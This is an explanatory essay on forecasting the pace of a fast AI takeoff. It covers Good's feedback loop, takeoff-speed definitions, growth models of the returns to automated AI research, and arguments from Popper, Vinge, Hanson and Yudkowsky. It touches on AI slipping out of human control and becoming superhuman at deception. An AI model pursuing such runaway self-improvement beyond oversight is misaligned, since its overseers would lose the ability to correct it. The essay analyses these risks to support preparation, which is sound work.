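# Why the pace of a fast AI takeoff is hard to predict, and how to prepare anyway

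## What a fast takeoff is and what predicting one would require

A fast AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months. A takeoff runs from when AI noticeably speeds up AI research to when AI is far beyond human ability. Nobody has observed a complete one. Researchers, companies and governments take the possibility seriously because AI already does part of the work of building AI, and because change at that speed would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. People who agree that a takeoff is likely still disagree widely about when it would start, how long it would last and where it would stop.

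### The feedback loop

The core argument dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good asked readers of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* to suppose a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the name now covers any takeoff driven by feedback, in which better AI does AI research faster and so produces still better AI. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*).

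Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. It doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last, how long each would take to design, or whether improvements would get harder to find. Growth equations try to settle that last question. Good admitted that he couldn't predict how machines designed by other machines would work, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

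Good's loop begins with a machine already far beyond people, whereas the loop that exists in 2026 began with much less capable machines and is only partly automated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own version in *When AI builds itself*. Building a new model takes engineering (writing code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Claude writes most of the company's code and can often work out a method when an engineer supplies only the goal. In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes.

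In research, Claude runs experiments that others specify, and it has begun to devise its own. In a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. People still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic finds that its models are furthest behind its staff in choosing goals.

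"Recursive self-improvement" refers to an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help. The Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies apply the term to any use of AI to help improve models, while others reserve it for the fully autonomous case. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the agency that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which fits the broader definition. Fully autonomous self-improvement had not begun by September 2026. By then, Claude could complete most of the work on some research tasks from a single high-level instruction, but under human supervision.

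### Timeline and pace

A timeline is an estimate of when a named milestone will arrive. Pace is how fast AI capability grows in calendar time, and how that rate changes. Two people with the same timeline can expect very different paces.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, shows this with a thought experiment in Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that sometime in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human rate, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

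On one view, AI can rapidly accelerate its own research through software alone. It becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On another view, this feedback begins only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. The acceleration then takes several years, and people outside the laboratories see signs of it before the 2028 milestone. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or continue at its present rate. People with any of these views can agree on the date of the milestone. Cotra suspects that much of the remaining disagreement over AI risk stems from these different expectations about what follows. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the country that holds it can probably impose its will on every other, but six months matter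 much less if research speeds up only a little.

### Three clocks

Whether a takeoff counts as fast also depends on which period is measured. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time between human-level AI and AI vastly beyond that level. He called a takeoff fast if this took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

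AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* presents that scale alongside a definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who measured takeoff speed by world economic growth. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test is therefore whether the economy grows very rapidly for a period before growth becomes explosive, and even the "slow" case would be unprecedented in modern economic history.

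In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the AI copies the work requires.

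Davidson estimates the economic value of the starting point. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so AI able to do a fifth of that work could add something like $10 trillion. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. With a threshold of 5%, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. He starts below human level because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about the period between AI that is hugely useful and AI that matches people. He counts tasks rather than economic output because AI's abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks hold back any effect on output.

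Different measures of takeoff speed can give very different results, as an invented case shows. AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and, after slow progress on the harder ones, 100% in 2045. World output doubles between 2038 and 2042, and first doubles within a single year in 2047. In 2045, the first system to match people at everything rewrites its own training methods and becomes vastly superhuman four days later.

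| Whose clock | What it times | Reading | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI | Four days | Fast |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes a one-year doubling | It does, by five years | Slow |
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of tasks to AI able to do 100% | Fifteen years | Slow |

Christiano uses "slow" to mean smooth. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word because a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than a sudden one. It argues that AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, while in a sudden one nobody applies it seriously until near the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away,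 but skiing down would still be very dangerous. One commenter on the forum post prefers to drop the labels, name a start and an end, and say how long the interval might last.

### Compute and effective compute

To explain how long a takeoff would last, a forecaster needs a measure of how much AI has to improve. A common measure is effective compute.

Developers build a modern AI model by training it. Computers work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that gets the same ability out of less calculation. Effective compute combines the two:

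effective compute = software quality × training compute

In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a training run in 2025 would have ten times the effective compute of an equally large run in 2020. Training compute is the number of calculations a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars a developer spends. Gains from better methods, better chips and bigger budgets therefore multiply. If methods and chips each become twice as good and the budget triples, effective compute grows twelvefold.

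The duration of a takeoff is then roughly distance divided by average speed. Suppose AI at the 100% mark needs a thousand times the effective compute of AI at the 20% mark. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the takeoff lasts three years. If that growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, the takeoff is shorter. A sudden speedup is most likely to come from software, because a better training method needs only someone to think of it and computers to test it on, whereas a better chip can't be used until a factory produces it.

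Davidson's framework rests on a strong assumption that some amount of compute, however vast, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. If the next stage needs a different kind of idea, we can't measure how far away it is in FLOP. The framework also doesn't treat training data as a separate input.

### What a detailed prediction has to get right

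A detailed prediction has five parts: the start, the speed, the order of events, the ceiling, and the response of people and governments.

The start of a fast takeoff is hard to date because AI's share of the work has grown gradually. A forecaster has to pick an observable threshold, and Davidson's difficulty with his 20% threshold shows how much judgment that takes.

Describing the speed of a takeoff takes more than one number, since progress could come in many small gains or a few large jumps, and the rate could change along the way. The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall pace. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Once Claude was producing much more code, human review became the bottleneck.

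The order in which AI gains capabilities determines which dangers and benefits come first. Davidson's model can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research and development, but not when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception. A government would badly want to know which of these milestones comes first.

Progress could reach a ceiling, since exponential curves sometimes turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for AI in the near future but describes how it could happen. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or chip factories and power grids might not keep up.

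The response is partly a choice, and the choices so far differ. Several heads of AI companies backed a call for slower development in September 2026. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Elon Musk said in March, the Associated Press reported, that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. The pace of change also affects the response. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid change would leave no time for the long deliberation and slow trial and error that institutions rely on.

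A forecaster with a 70% chance of getting each of the five parts right would have only about a 17% chance of getting them all right if the parts were independent. They are not quite independent, but 17% is a fair indication of how hard the prediction is.

Predicting the general form of an event requires much less information than predicting its timing and details. A mountain guide who finds heavy snow lying on a weak layer on a steep slope can tell that the slab, if it breaks loose, will gather speed, sweep up more snow and stop where the ground flattens. The guide can't tell when it will break loose, which gust or skier will trigger it, or which trees it will knock down. The general form follows from gravity and the layers in the snow, which anyone with a shovel can inspect, but the date and path depend on details too small to measure in time. Good's argument offers, at best, the guide's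 kind of knowledge, and with less evidence, because guides can learn from thousands of past avalanches. A takeoff forecast may also lead companies to race or governments to step in, whereas an avalanche forecast doesn't change the snow.

The same slope can illustrate the difference between a forecast, a scenario and a plan, which debates about AI often confuse. A forecast is a claim with a probability or range attached, which someone can score later, such as "a 30% chance of an avalanche this week". A scenario is one concrete, dated story, such as "the slab breaks at dawn on Tuesday and buries the road at the second bend". It may be very unlikely overall and still be useful to think with. *AI 2027*, a takeoff narrative published in 2025, is a scenario. "Close the road after 40 centimetres of new snow" is a plan, and it works without anyone knowing when the avalanche will come.

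*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), recommends using AI forecasts mainly to structure scenarios, then preparing for those that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation. Defence planners already treat a conflict over Taiwan this way, since they can disagree about how likely it is and still prepare for it. People who accept the same forecast may still choose different plans, as when a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently.

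## Arguments that the course cannot be known in advance

Better data could reduce some of the uncertainty about a takeoff, such as how much compute the next stage needs. Other obstacles to prediction may remain even with better data. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have given five main reasons to think so, and each has a reply that partly answers it.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper set out to refute what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its next stages. Marxism was a leading example. By 1935 he had arguments that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he went further and announced a refutation "for strictly logical reasons" (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). It has three steps:

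1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

One critic, writing in Mises Wire, regards the second step of Popper's argument as the key one. It rests on the idea that we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. In 2017, for example, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anyone who could have described it fully in 2016 would have invented it then. The argument applies especially to a takeoff, because a takeoff would consist largely of discoveries about how to build AI.

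But predicting what people will discover is different from predicting how fast they will discover things. An insurer can estimate quite well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Some technologies improve at a similarly predictable rate. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used that trend to estimate how powerful computers would be in 2008, without knowing how engineers would make the parts smaller. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky judged in 2008 that Moravec "more or less nailed it", in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

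Moravec also forecast that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind would need far less computing power, but he conceded that AI theory was too undeveloped for anyone to tell. People could use the trend to forecast computing power, but not what they could do with it. Sarma and colleagues grade today's signals in a similar order. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust. They give a medium rating to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it, and a low rating to predictions of specific dates.

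Popper's argument still applies when the next stage of AI depends on a single missing idea. One event has no rate to extrapolate, just as an insurer's tables are little help in predicting when a particular customer will die. A trend also lasts only as long as whatever produces it, and in a takeoff AI would gradually replace the people who have produced the trends so far.

### Minds beyond our own

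Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, first met the problem as a novelist. He never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (The letter appears in a passage of Vinge's that *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces.)

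Vinge (1993) generalized this difficulty in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that our models of progress come from a world in which human minds do the inventing, but that technology would soon create minds greater than ours, which would drive progress through Good's loop on ever shorter time scales. At that point, which he called the Singularity, "our models must be discarded". He compared the change to the one that separated humans from other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster.

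Vinge nevertheless made several predictions. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends four years from now. He thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also expected laws against it to fail, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure somebody else got them first. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore try to predict when a takeoff will start and how its early stages will go.

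How far those early stages extend depends on which of two kinds of mind Vinge described is doing the research. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but much faster, while a "strongly superhuman" one differs in a way that more speed would not make up for. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. If the AI researchers of an early takeoff are mostly weakly superhuman, what we know about human research might still apply after some adjustment for speed, but it probably wouldn't if they are strongly superhuman.

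The best reply to Vinge comes from chess. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could have played just as well, so its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not reliably predict what it would do next. They still knew that it would play to win, and they had good reason to think that it often would. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that the more capable we think a chess program is, the surer we become of the result and the less sure of the next move.

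A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows how you can be confident about who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. A move you thought unlikely is probably stronger than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. You can have the same expectations about each move but different ones about the result because you can't work through every sequence of moves to the end of the game.

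By the same reasoning, we can expect AI systems that are better than people at research to make faster progress than people would, without knowing what they will find. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because we know a chess program's goal, but a future AI system's goals may be unclear. It has a more serious gap when used to predict pace, because someone who is certain that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know whether it will take 25 moves or 70.

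### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested theories

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single hand-written AI program might go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. Much of the exchange was about what kind of reasoning could support either number.

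Hanson argued that people understand new things through abstractions, which pick out some features and ignore the rest. We consider a hammer's weight and volume to judge whether it is a nuisance to carry, but its length and conductivity to judge whether it is dangerous to hold up in a lightning storm. We learn which abstractions to trust for which purpose by trying them on many cases. Thousands of researchers had done this with the abstractions of growth economics over decades. Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had largely worked out himself, which treat the history of life and of thought as a history of ever better "optimization", or search for good designs. Few other people had used them. Hanson concluded that Yudkowsky's abstractions couldn't yet support a forecast of sudden takeoff, and that the tested ones made one look unlikely.

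Hanson cited the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. If self-improving tools could give a small group a runaway lead, this group was a good candidate. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

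Looking further back, he counted four times when growth had moved to a faster rate: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from this pattern that the next transition would take a few years at most and would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky replied that this comparison assumed what it was supposed to show. To put AI in the same class as farming and industry, Hanson already needed a view about what makes growth speed up and whether the same causes would still be at work. Yudkowsky distinguished three situations:

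- When engineers understand every part precisely, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket.
- When a problem resembles many earlier ones, as with another building project, the safest guess is that it will go as they did.
- When the underlying causes change, both methods fail. What remains is the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes and drawing rough conclusions only where the support is lopsided.

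Moore's Law depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. Yudkowsky was confident that progress would speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, but he would not say by how much, or whether the curve would still be exponential. He also argued that no one could have predicted the first molecule that copied itself from earlier trends. Nothing comparable had existed in the billions of years before it, and an observer who knew only that history would have dismissed the idea of a squirrel as insane.

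In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued his side of the dispute using the story of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. On the day, he correctly announced in advance which withdrawal of a control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining. *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

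Fermi had no earlier nuclear chain reactions to extrapolate from, but he could predict the first one because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking machines nearly that well. He hopes to answer broader, less exact questions, such as whether self-improvement would lead to further self-improvement at all, and he lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we probably can't know.

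Both men were right about the weakness in the other's method. A theory that nobody has tried on known cases can be wrong in ways its inventor doesn't notice, and a well-tested trend can break when its causes change. Both also backed routes to AI that have not led to the systems of 2026. Hanson guessed that computer emulations of human brains would come first, and Yudkowsky favoured hand-written programs, but today's leading models got their abilities through training on data. Popper's argument gives reason to expect such surprises. Hanson, who doubted a sudden takeoff, offered figures for the pace of change, while Yudkowsky, who thought a sudden takeoff much more likely, declined to give any. Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning can justify expecting a speedup, but planners can't use it to decide whether to prepare for one lasting a month or a decade.

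### The arithmetic of a long story

The multiplication that cut five 70% chances to 17% also applies to a detailed scenario, which comes true only if every step in it does. The steps need not be independent, as long as each one's probability assumes that the earlier ones have happened. If a story has fifteen steps and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole has a probability of

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

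An author who is rightly confident in each step of a story will still get the whole story wrong about four times in five. Readers may not notice, because added detail can make a story seem more likely, as laboratory experiments have found.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses this arithmetic against the best-known takeoff scenario. He supposes that the scenario depends on eight developments and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. If they are independent, as he assumes for simplicity, their joint probability is about 4 in 100 billion.

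That number is tiny almost entirely because the calculation treats the developments as independent. AI that is very good at AI research, the first big step in the story, would make the later, better systems more likely. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then about 1%, which is still low but about 270 million times Marcus's figure.

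Marcus's stronger point is that when one step in a dated scenario arrives late, everything that depends on it is delayed too. If steps are late more often than early, the scenario's dates will be too early even if its events and their order are right. He thinks *AI 2027* almost certainly underestimates the time available, by years if not decades.

In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the probability of "literally this scenario" extremely small and describes the story as one path through a branching tree. A takeoff can still be likely, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that include one. Similarly, a driver may well get from London to Edinburgh even though a prediction of every lane change would almost certainly be wrong.

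A single path can still be the most useful one to write down. Kokotajlo suggests that two people who disagree each write a dated scenario and find where the two diverge. The scenarios may match for three years before one has an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. The two people then know what they disagree about and roughly when events will show who was right. Conditional probabilities also show which step is in dispute. If a critic accepts the 90% estimate for fourteen of the fifteen steps but gives the remaining one only 30%, the probability of the whole path falls from 21% to about 7%.

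This works best when there are many scenarios to compare, but good ones are scarce. Kokotajlo's team held a contest to get more, which drew about fifteen entries, most of them very poor in his view.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can change what it describes, which social scientists call reflexivity. People who believe the forecast may invest more, race to build AI first, regulate it or halt its development, so a forecast that was accurate when written may become inaccurate.

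Moore's Law is a well-documented example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. It began as an observation, but the semiconductor industry then built its planning around it. Gordon Moore himself, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Moravec's hardware forecasts therefore succeeded partly because the industry was working to make the same prediction come true.

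A forecast can also have the opposite effect from the one its author wants. *AI 2027* was meant to slow the race to build powerful AI, but Marcus argues that it speeds the race up. In his view it is practically marketing material for companies that want investors to believe such AI is near, and its story of conflict between the United States and China feeds the fears of hawks in both countries. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry sometimes keeps him up at night. He expects companies to cite the scenario when they raise money or cut corners on safety, but he thinks they would otherwise find another excuse. He also says it would be silly to keep quiet about a cliff ahead in case the bus driver hits the accelerator. Neither man has measured the effect, so even its direction is uncertain.

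A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose that when people expect a milestone in *T* years, they adjust their spending so that it arrives in 2 + *T*/2 years. A forecast of ten years would then be wrong, because the milestone would arrive in seven, but a forecast of four years would be right even after everyone had read it.

Sometimes no single date can be both believed and correct, because people react to the forecast. Suppose governments will pause AI development if they believe a milestone is less than five years away, and the milestone takes ten years with a pause and four without one. If governments believe a forecast of less than five years, they pause and the milestone takes ten. If they believe a longer forecast, work continues and the milestone arrives in four.

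The forecaster can still publish the whole rule, which gives four years without a pause and ten with one. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts, partly because officials can't tell from a bare probability what difference their decisions would make. However, conditional forecasts are harder to check, since only one of the conditions ever occurs.

### What remains predictable

A detailed prediction of a takeoff has to cover its start, speed, order, ceiling and the human response. The five arguments cast doubt on different parts of such a prediction. Speed is among the most doubtful, because Vinge's argument, Hanson's and the one from reflexivity all apply to it directly.

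| Argument | Parts it makes hard to predict | What a forecaster can still predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popper | The order of discoveries; the start and the ceiling, where they depend on a missing idea | The rate of steady trends, such as growth in compute |
| Vinge | Speed, order and ceiling once AI is well beyond people | The start and the early stages; that progress will then be faster than people could manage |
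| Hanson | Speed, especially a sudden jump | The direction of change, and its speed where familiar causes still operate |
| Conjunction | All five parts together, in one exact story | Each part separately, and outcomes that many stories share |
| Reflexivity | The response, and through it the start and speed | What would follow from a stated response; any ceiling set by physics |

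## What growth equations say about the pace

Fermi could announce when his reactor would start because he could calculate *k*, the number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Growth economics has a similar number for AI research, the returns ratio *r*. If AI systems do all the research and *r* is above 1, progress keeps getting faster. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Knowing *r* and the starting rate would let us calculate the pace of a takeoff, but small errors in *r* change the answer a great deal, and current estimates have large errors.

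### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995 to describe research by people. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is software quality, the quantity that multiplies training compute in the formula for effective compute, and *E* is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software, which is easier to read:

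growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, software that is twice as good is twice as hard to improve by a given percentage, so a fixed staff's percentage gains shrink over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

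Now suppose that AI takes over all of the research while the number of computers stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant *k*. Putting this into the growth rate, and writing *c* for the constants, gives

growth rate = c × A^λ / A^β = c × A^ε, where ε = λ − β = β(r − 1) and r = λ/β

Multiplying by *A* again gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε). When *r* is above 1, ε is positive and every gain in software raises the growth rate. When *r* is exactly 1, software grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. When *r* is below 1, software keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

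The meaning of *r* varies between papers. It can stand for the returns ratio, λ/β, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent on *A*, 1 + λ − β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1 and are nearly equal when β is close to 1, so the difference is easy to miss. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, however, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's *r* is 1.5.

To find how long a given gain takes, add up the time spent on each small improvement along the way. If the starting growth rate is g₀, an *M*-fold gain takes

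t = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (ε × g₀)

or (ln M)/g₀ when ε is zero. The table below applies this to a thousandfold gain. It uses β = 1.01 and a starting rate that would double software every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, which makes g₀ = (ln 2)/4.5, or about 0.154 per month. For r = 1.386, ε is 0.39 and 1000^(−0.39) is about 0.068, so the gain takes 0.932/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 15.5 months.

| *r* | ε | Time for a thousandfold gain | Doubling time by then | Time to the vertical asymptote |
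| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | −0.202 | 98 months | 18 months | None |
| 1 | 0 | 45 months | 4.5 months | None |
| 1.1 | 0.101 | 32 months | 2.2 months | 64 months |
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 15.5 months | 9 days | 16.7 months |
| 2 | 1.01 | 6.4 months | 3 hours | 6.4 months |

All five cases start with the same growth rate, yet the thousandfold gain takes eight years in the slowest and about half a year in the fastest. The difference between 1 and 1.1 changes that time by more than a year, and no existing data could distinguish the two values.

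The last column gives the date by which *A* would pass every finite level. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the same type to world population. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity. Researchers generally take the asymptote to mean that some factor outside the equation must start to determine growth before that date, and they claim only that the curve could fit well for a large part of the growth in *A*.

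### How well anyone knows *r*

History offers one way to estimate *r*. If software improves at a steady rate, the push from growing research effort must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas. That means λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of software, and so

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and effort each triple every year, which makes *r* about 1. Their software figure comes from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. For effort, they note that staff at the leading companies has grown two- or threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

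But they also list other estimates of software progress, from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If effort still triples each year, *r* is about 0.83 with the low estimate and about 2.1 with the high one. With the table's other settings, a thousandfold gain would then take seven years at the low value of *r* and six months at the high one. The growth of effort is uncertain too, since companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than the older data suggest.

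Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all leave a substantial chance that it is above 1, but their ranges also extend below 1. These estimates rely on poor measures of research effort. Counting one field's research papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting one company's staff and computers misses what it learned from outside. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

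The value 1.386 in the table comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Li and colleagues give its central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which mean that each doubling of software takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Chan and his co-authors start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months and calculate that nine doublings take about seventeen months, after which progress is roughly ten times as fast.

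A λ of 1.40 exceeds the usual limit of 1. That limit makes sense when the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. But better software can also make each AI researcher quicker or more insightful, and because the model counts labour as E = kA, any such gain has to appear in λ. Suppose that λ for numbers alone is 0.7, and that doubling software quality gives twice as many AI researchers, each worth two of the old ones. Labour then grows as the square of *A*, and the equation behaves as if λ were 1.4. This reading is natural but not established, since Li and colleagues use 1.40 only as an illustration and don't derive it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that researchers understand the returns to intelligence poorly.

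Chan's paper also cites a 90% interval for *r* of 0.727 to 2.094. Li and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to that interval and get a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. They chose the distribution's shape, so the 74% is no more reliable than the interval.

These figures all assume that AI does all the research. For the partly automated research of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the returns ratio *r* by how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable and by how much more capable AI gets when software improves. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds people or computers. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score, so if *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

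After models had gained 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. That is a gain of 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their speedup, which would make the true product even lower. They also think the return per point is rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

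### Does scarce compute block the loop?

Setting E = kA assumes that research requires only thinking, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

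Economists often represent this with a formula that combines experimental compute *K* and research labour *L*, both set to 1 at the start:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both inputs are necessary. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and with *K* held at 1 the speed cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that ceiling is 32. Davidson gives a ceiling of about 30, even with an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is only 4 at −0.5 and about 1,000 at −0.1, and it disappears once ρ reaches zero.

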